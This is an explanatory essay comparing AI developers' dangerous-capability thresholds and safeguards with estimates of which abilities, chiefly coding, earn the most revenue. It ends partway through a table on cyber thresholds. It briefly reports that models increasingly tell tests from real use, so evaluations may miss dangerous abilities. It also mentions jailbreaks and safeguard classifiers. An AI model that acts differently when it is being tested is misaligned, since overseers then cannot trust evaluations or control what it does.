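# Do limits on dangerous AI capabilities fall on the most profitable ones?

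## What are dangerous-capability thresholds, and who says they bind only dangerous systems?

A dangerous-capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or regulator judges that an AI model could contribute to catastrophic harm, so specified protective measures must follow. These abilities are mostly hacking, helping with biological and chemical weapons, automating AI research, and acting for long periods without human direction. Thresholds apply to frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability reached so far. The companies that build these models wrote most of the thresholds.

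The practice dates from 2023, when METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, introduced the idea. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first such policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to write their own. By December 2025, four more had joined them and twelve companies had published policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The ministerial statement from the same summit had the backing of 27 nations and the EU (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026). California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework with thresholds and to comply with it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way of meeting obligations under the EU's AI Act, asks signatories for something similar. But most such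 measures were still voluntary at the start of 2026, according to *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

A limit like this is appealing because it doesn't restrict a model until the model becomes dangerous. But customers also pay for several of the abilities on the list, and companies are racing to improve them. How narrow the limits are in practice depends on how much the listed abilities overlap with the ones customers pay for.

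### How a threshold works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a useful specimen because OpenAI sets out each step in it. The company first decides which abilities to track. An ability qualifies if it meets five criteria:

- someone can trace a plausible causal path from the ability to severe harm;
- evaluations can measure the ability;
- the harm would be severe, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars;
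- the harm would be new, in the sense that nobody could bring it about in that form with the tools of about 2021;
- the harm would strike at once or would resist repair.

Each tracked ability has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" when it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and "Critical" when it opens a new kind of route to severe harm with no ready precedent.

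OpenAI then tests the model with easily repeated evaluations that stand in for the real ability, and calls in human experts and outside evaluators for closer study. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees both. In its May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets Californian and EU law, OpenAI concedes that a weak score on the stand-in tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a strong score does not establish that it has.

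Developers have handled this wide middle zone with caution. OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were. It did so publicly on August 7, 2026, when *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" Critical hacking ability in its forthcoming model Astra. Anthropic (2026) described the same problem in February. It judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below its threshold for AI research, but added that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed it was getting harder and depended on assessments more subjective than it would like. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices with biological weapons. The trigger is often the developer's doubt, so a model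 can come under a limit before anyone has shown that it is dangerous. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, so testing may miss a dangerous ability.

Holden Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank, proposes a way to shrink the middle zone. Every threshold would be paired with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For weapons, the test might be whether a model can walk an amateur all the way through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon. If the model succeeds, there is no practical way left to show that it lacks the dangerous ability, and Karnofsky argues that the developer should then act as though the model has it.

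Companies also disagree about what a threshold should measure. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, classify OpenAI's cyber thresholds as capability-based, because a model's capabilities alone are enough to trigger them. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is outcome-based, because it applies when the model's help adds expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The same model can therefore be above OpenAI's High threshold and below Google's.

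To translate between the two kinds of line, Anterola and colleagues estimate the expected yearly harm of each route of attack as

N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the damage that a success does. The model's contribution is the harm with AI minus the harm without it, summed over all routes. They then scale the AI-enabled harm by a factor for the manner of release. The factor is 1 when any customer can reach the model through a public interface, lower when the developer admits only vetted users, and possibly above 1 when anyone can download the model and strip out its protections. The numbers they feed in are their own illustrative guesses, as they state openly. What matters for commerce is the structure: a company can stay under an outcome-based line by changing how it sells a model, while a capability-based line stays where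 it is.

How much harm counts as catastrophic also varies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. That dollar figure is less than a hundredth of the one in OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework*. Yet the upper tiers for hacking and biology in the *Frontier Governance Framework* repeat the older document's High and Critical descriptions almost word for word, so OpenAI evidently did not calculate the capability thresholds from the harm figures. Karnofsky had already noted in 2024 that companies were publishing their thresholds with little explanation of how they had arrived at them.

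### What happens above the line

A capability-triggered limit is any restriction that takes effect when a model reaches such a threshold. These restrictions come in levels, and "binding" means something different at each level.

The mildest measure is tighter security, chiefly for the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run the model. METR found commitments to weight security in eleven of the twelve company policies. Security controls are the only safeguard OpenAI's framework prescribes when a model reaches the High level for AI self-improvement. The developer spends money and effort on security, but customers can still buy exactly what they bought before.

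Safeguards on use change the product, and all twelve policies include them in some form. In a typical design, which Anthropic described in October 2024, the company planned to control who gets access, run safeguard classifiers (separate programs that check requests and answers and block those they flag), do slower monitoring after the fact, and respond rapidly to jailbreaks (wording that tricks a model into breaking its rules). Customers lose the requests that the developer means to block, and some also lose harmless requests that look similar. How many harmless requests are blocked depends on the classifier's precision. In 2024, Karnofsky called it an open problem to make models reliably refuse harmful requests without refusing nearly everything.

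With restricted access, the developer still sells the full ability but chooses who can buy it, usually through tiered access, in which vetted users get the unrestricted model and everyone else gets a limited version. Anthropic planned to vet partners on their trustworthiness and on how beneficial their intended use was. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) keeps exemptions from the classifiers for trusted users. A hospital's research department may only have to complete some paperwork, but a small firm that fails the vetting is effectively banned from using the full ability.

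At higher capability levels, the developer withholds the model altogether. OpenAI commits to not deploying a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies. Developers can also restrict use by their own staff. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google DeepMind reviews a detailed safety argument before it launches a model past a relevant threshold, and that for advanced AI-research abilities it now requires the same review before large-scale internal use. A withheld model earns nothing from customers, and the company may also be unable to use it to build its next model.

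The most severe measure is to stop training. At the Critical level for any of its three tracked capabilities, OpenAI's rule is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. METR found that eight policies include conditions for halting development. A halt affects the dangerous model and every later product the company would have built from it.

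Those counts date from December 2025, and commitments at the highest capability levels have since become less firm. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy to separate what it plans to do itself from what it recommends to the whole industry. It declines to commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It does pledge to delay a model that passes its AI-research threshold while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but the pledge lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

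Hedged wording weakens other commitments. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's under its earlier policy, was 34%. The criteria are demanding for such a young field, and the researchers graded what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. Still, most companies use phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, which makes those commitments only weakly binding. California law adds a little force by allowing fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues point out that nobody has yet settled what counts as a violation.

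### Which abilities are on the lists

The table's category names for OpenAI come from its *Preparedness Framework*, and those for Anthropic come from its July 2026 policy. The names for Google DeepMind come from METR's comparison, and those for the EU's Code come from a summary by CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

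| Area | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Biological and chemical | Non-novel chemical/biological weapons production; novel chemical/biological weapons production | CBRN | CBRN |
| Hacking | Cybersecurity | none | Cyber | Cyber offence |
| AI research | AI self-improvement | Automated R&D in key domains | Machine learning R&D | none |
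| Loss of control | none | Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings | Misalignment | Loss of control |
| Manipulation | none | none | Harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation |

Weapons are the only area on all four lists. Anthropic's gap under hacking is recent. Anterola and colleagues report that the company named cyber operations as a concern in its earlier policy, put off defining a threshold, and then dropped the category in the 2026 rewrite, though it still tests for the ability. The gaps in OpenAI's column partly reflect how it classifies risks. It lists long-range autonomy and autonomous replication as "research categories", which it studies without applying the full set of measures, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* adopts the EU's four headings. Under the Code, companies are also expected to look for systemic risks beyond the four it names.

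### Capability triggers and compute thresholds

Laws often use a different trigger, the compute threshold, which is based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. A developer knows that figure before training begins and an outsider can estimate it from the hardware, whereas capability can be established only by testing, and the results can be disputed. But compute is an indirect sign of what a model can do, and it may be becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues note that improvements come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. OpenAI similarly says it tests more often because advances in reasoning can unlock new abilities with less training than before. Its *Preparedness Framework* accordingly does not depend on legal compute thresholds, though its compliance document does. A compute threshold can also cover a large harmless model while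 missing a small harmful one, so the claim that limits bind only dangerous systems is about capability triggers.

### Where the claim comes from

The idea that these limits affect only dangerous systems and leave the rest of the industry alone combines several more careful statements, though nobody quite says it outright.

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment, describes if-then commitments as promises of the form "if a model has capability X, then protections Y must be in place", with delay if the protections are not ready. It presents them as a way to prepare for catastrophic risks "without unnecessarily slowing" new technology. Karnofsky does not promise that the limits will be cheap, but he argues that they should impose costs only when a model has reached a level that justifies them.

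In a December 2024 sketch, Karnofsky keeps the list of triggers short by setting conditions for each "tripwire." It has to correspond to a plausible threat. The potential damage has to be very high, meaning a substantial likelihood of a catastrophe costing society more than $10 billion, or a nontrivial likelihood of one costing more than $100 billion. The protections have to be hard to put in place, because developers can adopt easy ones without committing in advance. The ability also has to be one that might appear fairly soon, which leads Karnofsky to picture the model as something like a remote worker who can write code, make plans and use the internet. In principle, he also asks that the damage the protections prevent outweigh their downsides, including the delay or loss of beneficial uses.

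Many harms fail these tests. Karnofsky gives the example of large-scale fraud, where early incidents might prompt banks to spend more on detection before the losses became too great. Six tripwires pass. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for amateurs and one for state programmes, and two concern hacking. The others are a dramatic fall in the cost of professional persuasion and the automation of AI research. Karnofsky calls the list a sketch and says further analysis may undermine the case for any of the six or identify others that should replace them.

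Company policies contain the same idea. OpenAI refers to "a limited number of AI capabilities" that could pose new risks of severe harm. Google DeepMind defines its thresholds by the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause severe harm along a foreseeable path, in a passage that METR reproduces. Flynn and colleagues say the company sharpened its definitions in 2025 to identify the threats that warrant the most rigorous treatment. Anthropic asks whoever decides which developers must submit risk analyses to try to spare the smaller ones.

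Capability thresholds also appear in international proposals. Karnofsky points to discussions at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose participants issued a statement in Beijing, and at the British AI safety summit. In his foreword to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, mentions capability thresholds and if-then commitments among the practical ways to reduce high-impact failures. The essay *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* proposes a treaty, building on a paper in *Science* in which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others recommended commitments that take effect if "red-line capabilities" appear in frontier systems. A version titled *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* responds to the objection that AI can do too much good to pause now. Under the treaty, signatories would stop only when someone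 found a red-line capability. The essay argues for signing early because a breakthrough could put very powerful AI only a few months of training away, which would be too little time to draft a treaty.

### The case for a narrow treaty

Such proposals rest on an argument about sovereignty, which combines the idea of a short list of red lines with an old observation about why governments sign agreements. The sovereignty cost of an agreement is the freedom to decide for itself that a state gives up by joining.

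1. A government loses sovereignty when an agreement takes over a decision that it would otherwise make itself, such as what its companies may build and sell, or which foreign inspectors may enter a data centre.
2. An agreement confined to catastrophic capabilities takes over only decisions about models that have those capabilities.
3. No government wants such capabilities loose, whether among its rivals or among its own criminals. On this subject it hands over a decision that it would probably have made the same way by itself.
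4. Ordinary commerce in AI, from translation to customer service to office software, stays under national law.
5. A government that signs therefore gives up little, and in return it gets protection against a catastrophe that begins abroad, which no domestic law can provide.

If-then commitments are also easier for states to accept because the restrictions start only when a model crosses a threshold, so a state gives up nothing today except the promise. The restrictions are mutual, so a government that accepts them does not fall behind the other signatories. A narrow deal therefore looks possible even between states that distrust each other and could never agree on a general AI law.

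Jackson and colleagues trace the idea of AI red lines to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which treat some risks as categorically intolerable instead of as something to manage. A landmine has one use, and banning it costs a country's farmers and shopkeepers nothing. The abilities on the threshold lists are dual-use, meaning they have both legitimate and harmful uses. OpenAI introduces each of its three tracked categories by its benefits: biological ability unlocks cures, cyber ability protects vulnerable systems, and self-improvement brings helpful abilities sooner. Whether the comparison with weapons bans applies to AI depends on the fourth step of the argument. That step would hold if a state could forbid the harmful uses and keep the rest, but if the only workable restriction is on the ability itself, the legitimate uses are lost too.

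A critic on the forum LessWrong asked whether the conditional treaty amounts to racing to the brink and hoping to be able to stop there. The essay says powerful signatories would have an interest in verifying each other's compliance, to which the same critic replied, "How, exactly?" Verification would affect sovereignty as well as safety, because inspectors would have to examine models that have not crossed the line to confirm that none has. The parties would also need to interpret the line in the same way. Anterola and colleagues found that companies' present thresholds are often impossible to compare or audit from outside, and they propose a common minimum with a shared procedure for measuring it.

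### Three readings of the claim

"Only dangerous systems are bound" can mean at least three things, and people slide between them easily.

On the definitional reading, a limit covers only systems that meet the stated definition of danger. This reading is closest to what the company policies promise. Whether it is true depends on how well the definitions and tests identify danger, and on whether models count as dangerous when developers treat them as above the threshold only because they cannot rule out that they exceed it. It also depends on whether "covers" includes testing, since every frontier model in scope must be tested and only the protective measures depend on a result above the threshold.

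The numerical reading is that a limit covers only a few systems, which one can check by counting models and developers. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter make this kind of claim in a statement under *AI Act Documents*. They say the relevant obligations apply to providers of the most advanced models on the EU market, and they name OpenAI's o3 as an example.

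The claim that limits bind only dangerous systems can be read commercially, to mean that they affect few sales. Counting models cannot settle whether that is true. Suppose, with invented figures, that companies sell a hundred models and a limit catches two. If those two bring in a small share of the industry's sales, the limit has little commercial effect. If they are the flagships that most customers pay for, it affects most of the industry's revenue, even though it covers only two systems and both may deserve the label "dangerous". The effect also depends on what the limit requires, because halting the release of a best-selling model cuts its sales and tightening its security does not.

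The sovereignty argument relies on the commercial reading, because a government deciding whether to sign an agreement cares less about how many models the agreement names than about what its companies and their customers would have to do without. That depends on which abilities make money.

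## Which AI capabilities earn the most money?

Coding is the AI ability with the clearest revenue behind it. Whether it is also the most lucrative depends on what one counts:

- current revenue, meaning what customers pay now;
- growth, meaning how fast that revenue is rising;
- price per unit, meaning what the seller earns from each user or each piece of work;
- value to the user, meaning what buyers save or gain;
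- expected future value, meaning what companies and their investors think an ability will earn later.

The ranking of capabilities varies with the measure. Coding currently brings in the most revenue, for example, but Anthropic's plans for future growth depend most on AI research, a capability that companies hardly sell.

Most published sales figures are run rates, which scale recent sales up to a full year. A fast-growing company's run rate can be far above its revenue for the year. Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to CNA's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). Its revenue for that year was about $4.6 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*.

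### Coding at Anthropic

Anthropic sells a coding agent called Claude Code. A programmer gives it a task, such as fixing a bug, and the agent reads the existing code, edits it, runs tests and hands back the result. It came out as a research preview in February 2025. A year later its run rate had passed $2.5 billion, and an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls it the biggest catalyst of the company's growth. Anthropic as a whole stood at $14 billion that month, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). Claude Code's share of sales was therefore

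2.5 ÷ 14 ≈ 18%.

Coding's full share was almost certainly higher, because the Claude Code figure leaves out payments from companies whose own coding tools send requests to Claude through its programming interface. Cursor, which makes a code editor, and JetBrains, which sells programming software, both had Claude Sonnet 4 as their default model until OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, according to *Anthropic's ChatGPT* (Asplund, 2025), an analysis for the investor-research firm Sacra. Cursor was taking in $500 million a year by May 2025. Two customers, whom the Los Angeles Times does not name, supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue.

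Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much coding revenue comes in this way. If, purely as an illustration, a third of the remaining $11.5 billion had come from makers of coding tools and from programmers who connect to Claude directly, coding would have made up 45% of the company's sales in February.

The 18% floor may also be too high, because people use coding agents for other work. About a fifth of the users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, were not developers in June 2026, according to *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. If a fifth of Claude Code's revenue also came from tasks other than coding, the floor would drop to about 14%.

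Later figures put Claude Code's share higher, but they are less reliable. The July 2025 row in the table below is Sacra's estimate. Huxiu's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), a second Chinese article, gives the Claude Code numbers from March 2026 onwards without a source, so they are also best read as estimates. The shares are calculated by division.

| Month | Claude Code run rate | Anthropic run rate | Claude Code's share |
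|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $0.4 billion | $5 billion | 8% |
| February 2026 | over $2.5 billion | $14 billion | 18% |
| March 2026 | over $6 billion | $19 billion | 32% |
| April 2026 | over $10 billion | $30 billion | 33% |
| June 2026 | over $14 billion | between $47 billion (May) and $65 billion (July) | 22–30% |

The March and April shares may be too high, because Huxiu's Claude Code figures are for the end of each month and the company-wide figures could date from earlier in the month. With sales growing by half in a few weeks, that difference could overstate the shares by a lot. Still, only a large error would bring the share back below 18%.

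Anthropic is also unusually dependent on coding, so its proportions would overstate coding's share of the whole market. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, surveyed 495 US business decision-makers in November 2025. It put Anthropic at 40% of business spending on language models and 54% of the coding category, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. If both percentages count the same kind of spending, coding weighs

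54 ÷ 40 = 1.35

times as much in Anthropic's sales as in the market overall. An 18% share at Anthropic would then correspond to about 13% across the market. Menlo has an interest in flattering Anthropic, which makes the 54% doubtful, but the general direction is plausible.

### Codex and OpenAI

OpenAI mostly reports Codex's success as a number of users. About 600,000 people used it each week at the start of 2026, more than 5 million by early June, and 20 million by late August. Part of that last increase came from a change in July, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer office tasks, and began including its users in the total.

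User numbers are weak evidence of sales because, as Huxiu points out, no public data show how many of these users become high-paying business customers. The best evidence is indirect. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the second, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, credited the recovery to its coding and work tools and admitted that the company had little presence in conversations about coding tools in the first half of the year, according to *Após semestre difícil, OpenAI vê receita anualizada crescer 70%, diz Brockman* (2026) in the Brazilian business magazine Exame. OpenAI's annualized revenue from businesses doubled in the quarter.

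That fits the view that coding drives sales, but it doesn't separate coding from other possible causes. In the same quarter, OpenAI also released a new family of models and cut prices sharply. Brockman's explanation combines Codex with ChatGPT Work, which is meant for office work.

Even OpenAI's total revenue is uncertain. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* reports that the company told investors its annual run rate was roughly $50 billion at the end of September, while another report had put it at $70 billion. The lower figure fits better with a $10 billion quarter, which works out at $40 billion a year, because sales rose throughout the quarter and the run rate at its end would be above the average.

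### Few messages, large bills

Coding can look minor in studies that count how often people use an ability. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to sort about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts by topic. Programming accounted for 4.2% of messages, while practical guidance, information-seeking and writing together made up nearly 80%. By mid-2025, more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work. The sample excludes business accounts and API traffic, where much professional coding takes place.

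Anthropic's usage study, the Economic Index, matches conversations to a standard US list of occupational tasks. In the September 2025 edition, computing and mathematical tasks made up 36% of a million conversations in the Claude app and 44% of a million exchanges through the programming interface. The ChatGPT and Claude figures differ partly because Claude has attracted far more programmers. Both samples predate the surge in coding agents in 2026.

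Companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word that a model reads or writes. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, publishes token counts. Asplund reports that just after GPT-5's launch, Claude Sonnet 4 was processing 361 billion tokens a week for programming on OpenRouter, and GPT-5 39.4 billion. This use came mainly through tools in which developers choose and pay for the model themselves. The counts show what some paying programmers preferred while GPT-5 was new, but they don't measure coding's share of all AI spending.

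Coding earns more per user than chat because it uses many more tokens. A chat question may use a few hundred tokens, while a coding agent reads many files, writes changes, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again, using more tokens each round. The price per token is the same whatever the customer does with the model. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, costs $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, whether it is repairing software or drafting a speech. Token prices therefore can't be used to rank abilities by revenue.

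Business customers' spending shows the contrast. Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, in October 2026. According to Wallstreetcn's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), business users who did not use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average in the third quarter. The top 5% of business users on Claude Code spent about 20 times as much, or close to $1,500 a month.

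In a hypothetical company where 4 of 100 employees each spend $1,500 a month on coding agents and the other 96 each spend $75 on AI for office work, the coders would account for $6,000 of the $13,200 monthly bill, or 45%. The comparison favours coding because it sets Anthropic's heaviest coders against its average office users, but coders would still account for a disproportionate share of the bill if the gap were smaller.

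In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received $13.06 billion in revenue from customers who pay by usage and $3.22 billion from subscriptions. Subscriptions include business plans as well as individual ones, so individuals must account for less than a fifth of sales. Many people pay nothing. Anthropic records the cost of serving them under sales and marketing because it hopes that programmers who like the free version will persuade their employers to buy the paid one.

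### The case for office work and subscriptions

Some evidence suggests that coding may not earn the most, because an all-purpose consumer chatbot could bring in more than the best-known coding agent. Brockman said in November 2026 that businesses now supply most of OpenAI's revenue. In a $10 billion quarter, everyone else could still supply nearly $5 billion, mainly people using ChatGPT for the ordinary purposes that Chatterji and colleagues describe. Claude Code's estimated June run rate of $14 billion comes to $3.5 billion a quarter. However, this compares the highest possible figure for OpenAI's non-business revenue with an unsourced estimate for Claude Code.

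The use of AI for office work is also growing quickly. In January 2026 Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent that reads files, moves between applications and completes multi-step business tasks without showing the user any code. Its early adoption outpaced Claude Code's at the same stage, according to the prospectus quoted in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). But Cowork had the advantage of launching when Anthropic had many more business customers. Fast adoption also doesn't necessarily mean high revenue, and the average of less than $75 a month suggests that most office users still buy very little.

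Claude Code's growth was slowing by the summer. Huxiu cites the data tracker TickerTrends, which put its growth over the four weeks to 10 August at 5.2%, compared with 20.8% for Codex. At that rate Claude Code would still nearly double in a year, but its estimated run rate had risen more than fivefold between February and June.

Anthropic's total revenue shows a similar slowdown. It was $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $16.96 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, so quarterly growth fell from about 147% to 47%. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and the company's other products is close to saturation. The blogger thezvi blames a run of less popular models and stronger competition, and expects growth to recover. Sales were still rising at the end of October, when annualized revenue reached about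 $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), compared with about $68 billion for the third quarter.

Comparing the two companies suggests that business customers bring in more money than consumers. Anthropic sells relatively little to individuals, yet it reported about $7 billion more revenue than OpenAI in the third quarter. The exact gap is unreliable because the two have historically calculated revenue differently. But if consumer subscriptions were the most lucrative part of the market, OpenAI would probably be well ahead, since its consumer business is far larger.

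### What buyers get for their money

Revenue shows what customers spent, and they may be wrong about what they are getting. The consultancy Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies that had invested in AI, and 40% reported cost savings below 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called concern about costs the fairest criticism of AI so far. The survey covers AI spending in general, so it doesn't show that coding tools save companies less than other AI tools do.

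Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Much of the extra code evidently did not lead to products that more people wanted.

One possible reason is that writing code is only one step in making software. Someone still has to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade people to use it, so faster coding can leave more work waiting at the later steps. Some of the extra code may also be useful but never reach the public, as when a bank repairs an internal payment system, and download counts would miss it. The finding therefore weakens the case that coding agents are worth what customers pay for them, but it doesn't settle the question.

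If the sceptics are right, some of today's coding revenue could easily be lost. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for what they use, and many of them can cut back at any time. Falling prices could also reduce revenue. Anthropic says its newest model, Claude Opus 5.5, costs customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5, so revenue from the same customers would fall unless they gave the model more work. So far they have. By September 2026, customers who were already buying a year earlier were spending about nine times as much, according to The Indian Express (2026).

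### What security buyers pay

There is very little evidence of how much money AI security capabilities earn. Anthropic's prospectus divides revenue by billing method, so it doesn't show what customers use the models for. The company sells a security product, Claude Security, which searches a customer's code for weaknesses and proposes fixes. Sacra describes it as a public beta, a trial version open to business customers, and gives no sales figure.

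If security work accounted for 1% to 5% of Anthropic's $81 billion run rate, it would bring in between $0.8 billion and $4 billion a year. The lower percentage fits a product that is still in trials, and the higher one allows for security teams that do the same work through Claude Code or the API. Both percentages are assumptions not based on data, and the true figure could lie outside the range. Even $4 billion would be less than a third of Claude Code's estimated run rate in June.

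Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its $33.24 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. Mint suggests that these customers probably include rival AI developers training their own models on Claude's answers. They could also include attackers, but the estimate doesn't separate types of violation.

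### AI research earns its money indirectly

Companies rarely sell automated AI research as a product. They use it to build their next model, so its value doesn't appear in their revenue.

Anthropic has published a measure of the value of its staff's use of Claude, based on the prices it charges customers. In April 2026, the monthly value overtook the company's monthly spending on personnel, excluding pay in shares. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that by September the monthly value was more than 250 times what it had been in January. By then, Claude was writing more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code, and the average engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

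List prices probably overstate what this use is worth. Anthropic pays only the cost of running the model, and its employees might use it much less if they had to pay the full rate. The total includes use by sales and operations staff as well as researchers. The study by Demirer and colleagues also gives reason not to treat a larger volume of code as an equal gain in output.

But Anthropic may also lose sales when its researchers use Claude because, according to its prospectus, it has had less computing power than its customers want. That makes internal use a better sign of what the company expects from AI research than a list-price figure alone.

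In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company believes it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is about 31 times its revenue of $35 billion over the year to September. It's unclear from the price how much investors expect from AI research and how much from selling agents to more offices, and some analysts expect most of AI's value to come from automating ordinary work.

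### A ranking of the four abilities

The table ranks coding, autonomy, hacking and AI research by current revenue, because that measure has the most evidence and a restriction on sales would affect it first. Autonomy here means acting for long periods without human direction.

| Place | Ability | How sure | What another measure would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coding | High for its lead over hacking and AI research, moderate for its lead over autonomy | Growth may favour office agents, and value to the user is in dispute |
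| 2 | Autonomy | Moderate, because much of its revenue is also coding revenue | It could overtake coding if office agents keep spreading |
| 3 | Hacking, including defensive security work | Low, because the estimate rests on assumed percentages | One large published contract or sales figure could move it |
| 4 | AI research | Moderate, because companies mostly use it themselves | It may come first on expected future value |

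Coding and autonomy are hard to separate because customers usually buy them together. Customers pay for Claude Code because it works through a task without someone directing each step, so all its revenue counts toward both. Coding ranks first only because it also includes simpler tools that suggest the next line as a person types. Autonomy also includes agents such as Cowork that do no visible coding, and if those already earn more than the simpler coding tools, autonomy should rank first.

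Third place is hard to determine for the same reason. A bank that uses Claude Code to find and fix a security hole in its payment system is paying for security, but the sale counts as coding revenue.

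## Do coding skill and hacking skill rise together?

Coding and hacking skill have risen together so far. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. METR's estimate for software engineering was 4.2 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). But the two skills could be rising for unrelated reasons. If better coding makes a model better at hacking, a developer that improves coding, its best-selling ability, also pushes the model towards a cyber threshold. If developers train the two skills separately, they could stop training hacking and keep improving coding.

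### What the cyber thresholds describe

OpenAI's cyber category covers a model's ability to help with "cyberdefense and cyberoffense". A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or by automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". A vulnerability is a weakness in software, and exploiting it means using it to make the software do something it shouldn't.

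A model reaches Critical if it can, without human help, find and build working "zero-day exploits" (attacks on flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about) for many well-protected critical systems. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against such targets "given only a high level desired goal".

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a single cyber level, which a model reaches by providing "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift is what the model adds to what people could do without it. Amazon's threshold applies when a model materially helps a moderately skilled person "discover new, high-value vulnerabilities" and automate their exploitation (reproduced in Jackson, Raman and colleagues, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, 2026).

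The table sorts these phrases by whether they would also fit a product for people who defend computer systems.

| Threshold | Also fits a defender's product | Fits only an attacker's tool |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets"; "discovery and exploitation" | none |
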